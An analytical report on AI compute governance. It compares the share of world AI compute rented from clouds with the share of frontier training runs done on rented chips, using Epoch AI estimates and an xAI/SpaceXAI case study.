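# Share of all AI compute in rented clouds versus share of frontier training runs on rented capacity

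## Two ways to measure how much AI compute is rented

Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Some developers own their chips, while others rent them from cloud companies. Renting gives a government a possible way to regulate developers, because the cloud company controls access to the chips and knows at least who the customer is and how much it uses. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose legally requiring cloud companies to keep records on large customers, verify who they are and what they run, and in some cases cut off those that break the rules. In one of their examples, a cloud company denies access to a developer without a licence.

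If a law required cloud companies to refuse unlicensed training runs, how many of the important runs they would see would depend on the fraction of the largest runs that developers carry out on rented chips. The fraction of all the world's AI chips that are rented out is usually a poor guide to that number, and a short equation connecting the two shows why.

### Chips, operations and owners

An accelerator is a chip built for AI workloads, and "compute" is the usual shorthand for the capacity that such chips supply. The large American developers mostly use Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Because one model of chip can be many times faster than another, Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns and uses AI hardware, counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's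 figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot calculate in 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

H100e measure a stock of machines, while the size of a training run is a total amount of work. Researchers state it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of the kind these chips perform. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP. The number of chip-hours a run needs is its FLOP divided by the chip's peak speed per second, by the fraction of that peak the run achieves in practice (its utilisation), and by 3,600 seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this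 formula with a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. An H100 calculating in 16-bit numbers peaks at 9.89×10^14 operations per second, so at 25% utilisation a run of 5×10^25 FLOP needs about 56 million chip-hours. That is 23 days on 100,000 chips or 117 days on 20,000. The same run needs about 94 million chip-hours at 15% utilisation and 40 million at 35%.

Those chip-hours can come from in-house or rented capacity. In-house capacity belongs to the developer or its parent company, while rented capacity belongs to another company and the developer uses it under contract. Rentals range from a few chips by the hour to dedicated capacity, where one tenant reserves a large block of machines, often a whole site, for several years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of roughly 300,000 H100e that belongs to the rival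 developer xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Such a deal is formally a rental, though it has little in common with the usual picture of a cloud, in which thousands of customers share a pool of machines.

It is also not always clear who owns a chip. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally, by who controls them, and warns against reading its figures as a record of financial assets. Outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a site that Meta is building. Microsoft rents machines from neoclouds (newer, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly offer AI accelerators) and then rents them out to its own customers. Epoch AI counts compute that a developer rents as belonging to the cloud company, so its table of owners doesn't separate out the Google or Amazon chips that outsiders use.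 Calculating the rented fraction therefore also requires knowing what each owner does with its machines.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. A chip also has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips, and its arithmetic units sit idle while it waits. Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100 designed around American export controls, counts the same as an H100 in H100e because it has the same peak speed. But it has worse memory and interconnect bandwidth, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it.

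The distortion can be large. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on inference, the running of finished models to answer requests, using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In the test case, as described by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request carries a context of 262,000 tokens (fragments of text) that the system has already stored, and the chip processes about 1,000 new tokens. On this workload, one Nvidia GB300 does as much work as eight H200s, a much wider gap than the two chips' 8-bit speeds would suggest. By the middle of 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up about 73% of the world's capacity by the index but only 50% of the world's peak 8-bit compute.

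The rented share of the world's compute depends on the unit used to measure it. If owners rented out every Blackwell chip and kept all other accelerators for themselves, the rented share would be 50% in H100e and 73% by Li's index. Growth rates also depend on the unit. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit compute over the same year. When Epoch AI checked the index with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The index also describes one kind of inference, so it would be an odd unit for training.

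A more modest fix is Total Processing Performance, which Epoch AI uses when it compares chips by price. It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format. An H100's 16-bit speed is about half its 8-bit speed, so its score is nearly the same in both formats, which avoids the problem of switching between them. The measure does not include memory or networking.

Errors in the chip count add to errors in the H100e unit. Estimates of the world's stock start from sales, and a chip may wait months between delivery and use. With a lag of one quarter, the compute in operation at the end of 2025 was about a fifth below the amount sold; with a lag of two quarters, it was two fifths below. Epoch AI has most confidence in its Nvidia figures and least in those for Amazon's Trainium, which Anthropic rents in very large numbers. The H100e is still useful for estimating the rented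 share, because an error that inflates every chip equally cancels when rented compute is divided by total compute. Errors that are larger for some kinds of chip remain, because those kinds are spread unevenly between companies that rent and companies that own.

### Final runs, experiments and inference

A frontier developer trains models that are among the largest and most capable of their time. Only a small part of its compute goes to final training runs, which produce the models it releases and are the runs people have in mind when they talk about licensing training. Before a final run, the company uses compute for experiments, which include smaller trial runs, runs that reduce the risk of a costly failure, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that it never releases. It then uses compute for inference, which is running the finished model for users.

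Epoch AI reconstructed this split for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports on documents OpenAI had shown investors put spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a spread of two years, which implies $2 billion of research spending in 2024 itself and about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) together. OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware that year, so its cloud bill represents its whole supply of compute. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These assumptions give a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, and even the high end is less than a quarter of the R&D total.

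Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending on compute. They did the same for two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending, and found 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Much of MiniMax's higher figure comes from one family of video models whose training cost they had to guess, and without that family the figure falls to 12.2%. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ a great deal in size and business, and each spent most of its R&D compute budget on experiments and other research.

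Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Spending is still a better measure of rented capacity than a count of operations, because a tenant pays for a chip-hour whether or not the chip is busy.

The final training run's share of compute is smaller still when inference is included, at about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending on the 2024 figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D had taken the larger part in 2024. A developer may therefore rent or own an enormous fleet of chips but use only a small part of it for the runs that a licence would cover.

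### The two shares and the equation between them

The aggregate share, s, is the fraction of the world's AI compute that its owners rent out. The frontier share, f, is the fraction of frontier training that developers do on rented capacity. A frontier training run is one that produces a frontier model, and f has a definite meaning only once we choose how to count such runs.

Now divide the world's compute over some period, say all the H100e-hours of one year, into two parts. Frontier training takes a fraction w. Everything else takes 1 − w: inference, smaller models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks, scientific computing. Let g stand for the rented fraction of everything else. Then

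s = w·f + (1 − w)·g

This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about how anyone behaves. The rented hours of the world are the rented hours in frontier training plus the rented hours elsewhere. Solving for the frontier share gives

f = (s − (1 − w)·g) / w

Someone who knows s and w but not g can still set limits, because g has to lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible f comes from supposing that everything outside frontier training is rented (g = 1), and the highest from supposing that none of it is (g = 0). So f lies between

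(s − (1 − w)) / w and s / w

and where these expressions fall below 0 or rise above 1, the limits are simply 0 and 1.

Suppose 60% of the world's compute is rented and frontier training uses 5% of the total, so s = 0.6 and w = 0.05. The lower expression is then (0.6 − 0.95)/0.05 = −7 and the upper is 0.6/0.05 = 12. Both are outside the possible range, so f could be anything from 0 to 1. If all frontier training runs on rented chips, 58% of the remaining compute must be rented to bring the total to 60%. If none of it does, 63% of the remaining compute must be rented. It would be very hard to tell these two cases apart using aggregate data.

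If s stays at 0.6 but frontier training takes half of all compute (w = 0.5), the lower expression becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. Even if all compute outside frontier training were rented, it would account for only 50 of the 60 percentage points. The other 10 must come from frontier training, and they equal a fifth of its compute. The upper expression is 1.2, but a share can't exceed 1, so f can be anything from 0.2 to 1.

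Both values of w are somewhat realistic, depending on what counts as the frontier. If the frontier includes everything the richest developers do with their chips, w might be near one half, because Epoch AI thinks the top five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it includes only final training runs, w drops to a few hundredths. Epoch AI's reference figure for the world's working stock at that date is 16 million H100e. At the utilisation assumed earlier, that many chips would complete the example run's 56 million chip-hours in three and a half hours.

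The aggregate share is informative about f only when the frontier takes a large part of all compute. The lower limit on f rises above 0 only when w is greater than 1 − s, and the upper limit falls below 1 only when w is greater than s. At s = 0.6, the aggregate share doesn't constrain f unless the frontier takes more than 40% of the world's compute. With the same s and w = 0.8, f must be between 0.5 and 0.75.

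Estimating g, the rented fraction of the rest of the market, is very unlikely to give a precise value for f when w = 0.05, because the formula for f multiplies any error in g by (1 − w)/w, which is 19. Even an estimate of g that is accurate to within one percentage point leaves f uncertain by 19 points either way. The formula multiplies errors in s by 20. Finding out where a handful of developers train their models is far easier than measuring the rest of the world's chips that precisely.

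Rearranged, the equation becomes s − f = (1 − w)·(g − f), so the aggregate share exceeds the frontier share when the rest of the world rents a larger share of its compute than the frontier does, and falls below it when the rest of the world rents a smaller share. Both cases are plausible. If the leading developers train on their own machines while thousands of smaller firms rent, the aggregate share is large and the frontier share is small. If the leading developers are young companies that rent everything, while owners of big fleets use most of their chips for their own products, the frontier share is larger.

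Changes in the aggregate share over time have the same weakness. If w is 0.05 and every frontier developer moved all its training from rented to owned machines, f would fall from 1 to 0, but the aggregate share would fall by only five percentage points. An estimate built from sales figures and analysts' guesses could easily miss a fall that small. A five-point fall also wouldn't prove that developers had moved their training, since a small change in g would have the same effect.

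### Three choices that change the answer

To get f one has to look at the runs themselves and count, and three decisions shape the result.

The rented share depends partly on what counts as rented. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside Google, trains on machines that belong to its parent company, which this report counts as in-house capacity. Heim and colleagues instead use "compute provider" for any entity that gives access to large-scale computing power, including companies that supply mainly themselves, because otherwise a developer could escape the rules by classing its use as internal. Under their definition, nearly every large run has a provider, and the remaining question is whether that provider is independent of the developer. Sites that a developer controls but outside investors partly own can be counted as either rented or in-house, and so can a campus built for a single tenant.

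Measuring the share of frontier runs also requires deciding what counts as one. A threshold in FLOP is the obvious test, but a larger run doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected R&D spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A threshold between the two would include GPT-4.5 and miss GPT-5. Epoch AI also presumes that OpenAI built its first reasoning models by further training GPT-4o and its smaller version, using somewhere between 1% and 30% of the original compute. It isn't obvious whether that further training is a separate run or part of the earlier one. A regulator who worries about what a model can do inside the company may also want to count large experiments that never lead to a release.

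The remaining choice is whether to count each run once or weight it by its size. Five hypothetical runs show how much this and the earlier choices can change the result. The largest uses 4×10^26 FLOP at a site that the developer controls and outside investors own. The other four use 10^26 FLOP each, three on ordinary rented capacity and one on the developer's own chips.

| Which runs count, and how | Investor-owned site treated as in-house | Investor-owned site treated as rented |
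|---|---|---|
| All five, each counted once | 60% rented | 80% rented |
| All five, weighted by FLOP | 37.5% rented | 87.5% rented |
| Only runs above 2×10^26 FLOP | 0% rented | 100% rented |

The share of the same five runs that counts as rented can be anywhere from none to all. Counting each run once suits a regulator who wants to know how many developers a cloud rule would affect, while weighting runs by size suits one who thinks danger grows with compute.

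The equation for s holds only if f is a weighted count of runs, and strictly only if the weights are chip-hours, because s and w are fractions of capacity. A run that uses its chips inefficiently takes up more capacity than its FLOP count suggests. If f comes from counting every run equally, even the limits derived above do not apply. For example, with w at 0.5 and s at 0.6, one very large rented run could satisfy the equation while nine smaller runs took place on chips that the developers own, and f by simple count would be 10%.

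## How much of the world's AI compute sits in rented clouds

Researchers have much better data on who owns AI chips than on who rents them, so an estimate of the rented share of all AI compute has to start from ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data-centre fleets) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

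Epoch AI's dataset, AI Chip Owners, lists a chip under its owner whether the owner rents it out or uses it for its own products. So the 71% can't be read as the rented share, even though four of the five companies run large cloud businesses.

### Who owns the chips

Google owns the most AI compute, about 5 million H100e or roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Meta at 2.3 million. Amazon owns about 2.5 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), an article on the same dataset. If these four companies and Microsoft hold 71% of a world total of 20 million, Microsoft must own about 3.4 million.

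Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has about 0.85 million H100e. xAI, renamed SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it, had about 0.55 million. That leaves about 3.4 million for everyone else.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis of the same data put the five hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. In both versions, the share rises by six to eight points over two years. The final levels differ by about four points, so any share derived from these figures is unreliable to the nearest percentage point, and even its tens digit is uncertain.

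### How Epoch AI builds the estimate

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the company has sold by splitting its reported revenue between chip types, using remarks from earnings calls, and dividing by estimated prices. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, of which $102.3 billion came from computing hardware.

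Dividing the chips between buyers is harder, because Nvidia doesn't name its customers in its accounts. It discloses roughly how much of its revenue comes from the biggest ones, usually about half, and Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet, through January 2025.

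Epoch AI adjusts these shares where other evidence contradicts them. If Meta had kept buying 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, the part of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen, during a year in which Meta was rapidly building AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also corrects for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than other buyers, each of their dollars buys

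(1 − h·d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, the correction adds 3% to 6% to their chip counts.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. It assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies. It estimates xAI's fleet from the capacity of xAI's data centres. CoreWeave reports its electrical power in filings, and the total rose from 360 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 850 a year later. Epoch AI converts this to chips by estimating how much power each generation draws. The result is 0.78 million H100e in operation, or 0.85 million including chips CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed.

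Epoch AI estimates most owners' compute with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations of the uncertain inputs and records the spread of results. The 90% interval is 4.25 to 5.85 million H100 equivalents for Google and 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta.

Those intervals don't capture every problem, and the least reliable estimate is for Amazon's fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* puts 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in two data centres built for Anthropic. Epoch AI guesses that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips, which would make 2.6 million, but Amazon disclosed a total of 1.4 million by early 2026. At about 0.66 H100e per chip, the difference is 0.8 million H100e, or about a third of Amazon's estimated fleet. Removing all of it would lower the five hyperscalers' share by only about one percentage point. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta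 and Microsoft design for themselves, because they make far fewer of them than Google or Amazon.

### What is in "Other"

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining 3.4 million H100e. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, may own most of it. Nvidia made about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States promote. Companies own most of these chips, though, and many of those companies are neoclouds. The rest belongs to businesses that run their own machines, such as Tesla with 120,000 H100e, and to research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Some of the 3.4 million H100e may be in China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that between 0.3 million and 1.6 million H100e of chips have been smuggled there.

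CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that neoclouds own most of "Other". If the estimate is true when size is measured in H100e, those 15 together own less than 0.85 million, and neoclouds reach a majority of "Other" only if dozens of smaller companies and the Asian ones own about as much again. CoreWeave has an interest in looking big, so the estimate isn't decisive, but it is a reason to use a wide range for the neoclouds' share.

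Market surveys of the wider cloud business don't show how much AI compute sits in rented clouds. Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* reports Synergy Research Group figures that give neoclouds 2.5% of the cloud market and hyperscalers 48% of all data-centre capacity, but these include ordinary servers for websites and databases. Synergy also finds that hyperscalers lease about 40% of their capacity from other companies, but this refers to buildings, and leasing a building doesn't change who owns the chips inside.

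### What cloud companies keep for themselves

Epoch AI describes three uses for a hyperscaler's chips: renting them out, supplying the company's own AI laboratory, and running AI inside its products, such as the systems that rank advertisements. Epoch AI says it does not know which use is largest.

Meta has no cloud division, so none of its AI compute counted as rented out in 2025. Oracle, by contrast, uses its AI chips mainly to rent out capacity. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025.

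Even that half includes a lot of compute that nobody rents. When a company pays to send requests to Google's Gemini, Google Cloud books the sale, but Google runs the chips and the customer buys only the model's responses. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of the cloud half served Google DeepMind's models in this way, with a 90% interval from 20% to 61%. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on similar terms. The chips it used for this at the end of 2025 may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own rented fleet, or about 0.4 million H100e.

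Microsoft and Amazon together own about 5.9 million H100e, nearly 30% of the world's total, but nobody outside the two companies seems to know how much of that they keep for their own use. Because their share is so large, this gap in the data matters more than any other.

### A low and a high estimate

The figures below are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's ownership numbers. A chip counts as rented if a company other than its owner controls what it runs. All figures are for the end of 2025, in millions of H100e, and assume every owner had the same fraction of its chips installed and running.

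| Owner | Owns | Rents out (low) | Rents out (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Microsoft and Amazon | 5.9 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese companies | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Other | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| World | 20.0 | 4.95 (25%) | 13.85 (69%) |

Both cases exclude the internal half of Google's compute. They also exclude the share of the cloud half that serves DeepMind's models, taken as 61% in the low case and 20% in the high case. SpaceXAI counts as zero because SpaceX began renting out its data centres only in 2026.

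Microsoft and Amazon rent out a fifth of their chips in the low case. In the high case they rent out all of them, which is certainly too much. The fifth comes from Amazon, where the campuses built for Anthropic held at least 0.5 million of the company's 2.5 million H100e. Applying it to Microsoft is a guess, because there is no comparable figure for that company. Oracle rents out 80% in the low case and 100% in the high case. Neoclouds hold a third of "Other" in the low case and nine-tenths in the high case. Chinese owners rent out nothing in the low case and everything in the high case, because there is no evidence for a figure in between.

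In a middle case, where Microsoft and Amazon rent out half their fleets and the other rows also take middle values, about 45% of the world's AI compute is in rented clouds. Every ten percentage points of Microsoft's and Amazon's combined fleet shifted from own use to rental adds three points to that share. The Microsoft and Amazon row accounts for more than half of the gap between the low and high estimates.

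Some chips are rented twice, as when Microsoft rents machines from a neocloud and then rents them to its own customers. Epoch AI infers that Microsoft accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, which would represent more than half a million H100e if revenue roughly tracks capacity. Adding up what each cloud company supplies to customers could count these chips under both CoreWeave and Microsoft, inflating the aggregate share by about three percentage points. The table avoids this by listing each chip only under its owner. CoreWeave's chips count as rented whether Microsoft rents them out or uses them itself, because CoreWeave owns them and somebody else decides what they run.

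The low estimate, that the world rents about 4 million H100e out of a working stock of 16 million, is probably too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic 1.19 million, and cloud companies own virtually all of it. Together, the two companies use 18% of the working stock. The low estimate would leave only about a million H100e for all other tenants, including ByteDance, which rents from Oracle, and Nvidia, which rents capacity for its own model research.

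The high estimate is probably too high, because it requires tenants other than OpenAI and Anthropic to rent about 8 million H100e. The five largest frontier developers use about 6.1 million of the 16 million, and Google and Meta keep roughly another 1.6 million for products such as advertising. That leaves about 8.3 million in the rest of the world. Nearly all of it would have to be rented, yet it includes the chips that Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and the national laboratories use themselves. The true share is therefore probably well inside the range, but anything narrower than a third to three-fifths would be hard to defend.

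### The world total, and what has changed since 2025

Both the world's stock of AI chips and Epoch AI's estimate of it have grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e, and its later estimate is about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Allowing for the delay between sale and installation, perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running. The gap between chips sold and chips running is large because sales are growing so fast. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

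Epoch AI's ownership series stops at the end of 2025 because its figures for early 2026 were unfinished when it made the estimate. Later evidence on who owns compute is mixed. Nvidia said that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, which would raise the share of neoclouds and other small owners. But Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, or about 40% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Not all of these TPUs will belong to Google, since Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself. Purchases like that lower the rented share, while SpaceX's new rental business raises it.

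*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives a July 2026 total of about 12 million H100e for more than 60 very large sites, and describes this as 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The percentage is hard to use because the 12 million includes sites still under construction, while the world total covers only deployed compute. It also implies a world total of 44 million H100e, whereas 20 million tripling every year would have reached only about 38 million by then.

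### The frontier developers' part

Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 38% of a working stock of 16 million, consistent with Epoch AI's judgement that the five probably used less than half. If a longer installation delay reduced the stock to 12 million, the same total would be 51%, but the delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta.

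With this broad definition of the frontier, w is about 0.38 in the equation for s. The rented fraction of the frontier's compute could then be at most 66% if the aggregate share is 25%, and at least 18% if the aggregate share is 69%. The true aggregate share most likely falls between 38% and 62%, and in that range the equation allows any rented fraction from 0% to 100%.

This could change if the leading developers keep outgrowing everyone else. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what happens if this continues. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world triples. Each year their share grows by a factor of 4/3, so after t years it is

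0.2 × (4/3)^t

They pass 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after just under five. The formula gives 100% after 5.6 years, so the two growth rates can't both last longer than that.

When the two developers would reach 80% depends heavily on how fast the world's total capacity grows. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the two developers would have only about 52% after five years and would need more than seven years to reach 80%. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity slowed to that pace and the two developers' compute still quadrupled each year, they would reach 80% in about three years.

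The leaders' own growth might slow first. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI reads as perhaps 12. That would mean its power grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold, though newer chips do more work per watt. Once the leaders had absorbed most of the market, quadrupling their compute every year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending annually, from a base that Epoch AI puts near $1 trillion.

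A frontier that large would make the aggregate share much more informative. The equation's lower and upper limits on f are (1 − w)/w apart before they are cut off at 0 and 1. That gap is 4 at w = 0.2, four times the whole possible range of f. It is 1 at w = 0.5, which the two developers reach a little over three years into Epoch AI's illustration, and 0.25 at w = 0.8. With w at 0.8, an aggregate share of 90% would mean that the frontier rents at least 87.5% of its compute, and an aggregate share of 30% would mean that it rents at most 37.5%.

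But those limits apply to all the compute the two companies use. If final training runs took 7% of it, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they would account for less than 6% of the world's compute even if the two companies held 80% of it. The limits would again be useless for final runs alone. To draw any conclusion about those runs, a regulator would have to assume that developers use the same mix of rented and owned machines for them as for everything else.

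## SpaceXAI: the largest known training runs on a small share of the world's chips

SpaceXAI trained the largest models that have a public estimate of training compute, and it did so with about 4% of the world's working AI chips. Elon Musk, who also runs the rocket company SpaceX, founded it as xAI in 2023. Epoch AI's median estimate of the company's compute at the end of 2025 is 635,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 587,000 to 787,000. Two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, supplied at least 554,000 of that, and smaller sites and rented cloud capacity supplied about 61,000. The median is higher than the 615,000 total of these parts because Epoch AI allows a one-in-three chance that some of a second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running.

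Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, and no model has a larger public estimate. Only xAI would have exceeded a threshold set just below that size in mid-2025, and it trained on chips it controlled. The share of frontier training runs on rented capacity would therefore have been 0%, in a year when clouds rented out somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

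### Where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI started out as a tenant. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle. That September it opened Colossus 1 with 100,000 H100s of its own, and by February 2025 it had added another 100,000 chips of the same generation. When it launched Grok 3, and again when it launched Grok 4, xAI named Colossus as the training cluster.

The runs were probably too large for xAI to have used the Oracle cluster instead. At the 25% utilisation assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million H100-hours, which is 47 days on the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 and nearly eight months on Oracle's 20,000. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP would take 117 days on 200,000 chips and more than three years on the Oracle cluster, which is longer than xAI had existed.

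Grok 3 and Grok 4 may not be fully separate runs. xAI described Grok 4 as the result of very heavy further training of Grok 3's reasoning, so part of the 5×10^26 FLOP may also have gone into Grok 3. In its report on thresholds, Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions trained further from it as one model. By that rule, xAI may have done one run instead of two, but either way it did the work at Colossus 1.

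xAI never stopped renting altogether. Epoch AI thinks there is a good chance that it still used the Oracle cluster in 2026, and has tried to bound its cloud bill from SpaceX's accounts. SpaceX's expenses on "infrastructure and cloud computing" for AI rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but that line also seems to cover running costs and the depreciation of equipment other than GPUs. Epoch AI settles on $1 billion to $2 billion a year for cloud computing. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e, a small part of the fleet.

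### What "owned" means when investors buy the chips

xAI turned to outside investors to help finance Colossus 2. Press reports in October 2025 described a plan in which a company set up for the purpose would raise money from investors, including Nvidia, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. The lease payments would repay the investors, who would hold the chips as security, and xAI would not have to pay for the chips up front.

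This is legally rented capacity, but xAI chooses the site, runs the machines and decides what they compute, so Epoch AI lists them under SpaceXAI. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or 278,000 H100e. If the investors' company had bought all of them, half of the capacity at the two Colossus sites at the end of 2025 would have counted as rented based on legal ownership, but none of it based on control. Grok 3 and Grok 4 came before this arrangement, so it doesn't affect whether their training runs count as rented.

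Outsiders also own part of the power supply. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes about 900 megawatts of gas turbines for xAI that will belong to a joint venture owned 50.1% by the turbine company Solaris and 49.9% by xAI. This doesn't affect who owns the chips, but a developer that owns its cluster can still depend on generators in which it has a minority stake.

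### Largest known is not largest

Outsiders can estimate the compute used in xAI's runs because Musk and SpaceX publish chip counts and dates, which most other leading developers don't do. Epoch AI notes that it has limited data after early 2025 on closed frontier models, whose developers keep the weights and training details private. The closed models of 2026 have no public compute estimates, so Grok 4 ranks first on a list that lacks figures for most of the newest models.

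Missing data was already common before that. Of about 70 notable new models in 2023, only 44 had a known training compute figure. Epoch AI argues that such gaps make little difference to its forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold, because the forecasts with and without the missing models converge, from 61 and 88 for 2025 to 140 and 155 for 2030. That is reasonable for a count of models, but it doesn't help identify the largest run, because a single missing model can change the answer.

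The ranking is uncertain even for early 2025. The chip counts and durations that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated GPT-4.5's cost imply between 0.8×10^26 and 3.5×10^26 FLOP at 25% utilisation, so OpenAI may well have passed 10^26 at about the same time as xAI.

By 2026 several sites could have quickly completed a larger training run than Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, reached 690,000 H100e in March 2026. At 25% utilisation the whole campus would complete 5×10^26 FLOP in 34 days, and a third of it would take a little over three months. Nobody outside the companies knows whether such a run took place, and a campus can serve many jobs at once. Still, Grok 4 is unlikely to be the largest run by the end of 2026.

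A list of known runs probably overstates how much frontier training is done on owned compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their compute and their newest models are among those without estimates.

### The chips that changed category

SpaceX had hurried to build the Colossus sites for its own models, but Musk eventually said the company did not need all of the capacity, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* puts the site at 276,000 H100e, below the rounded 300,000 that Epoch AI used when the deal was new. Anthropic began using part of Colossus 2 in June.

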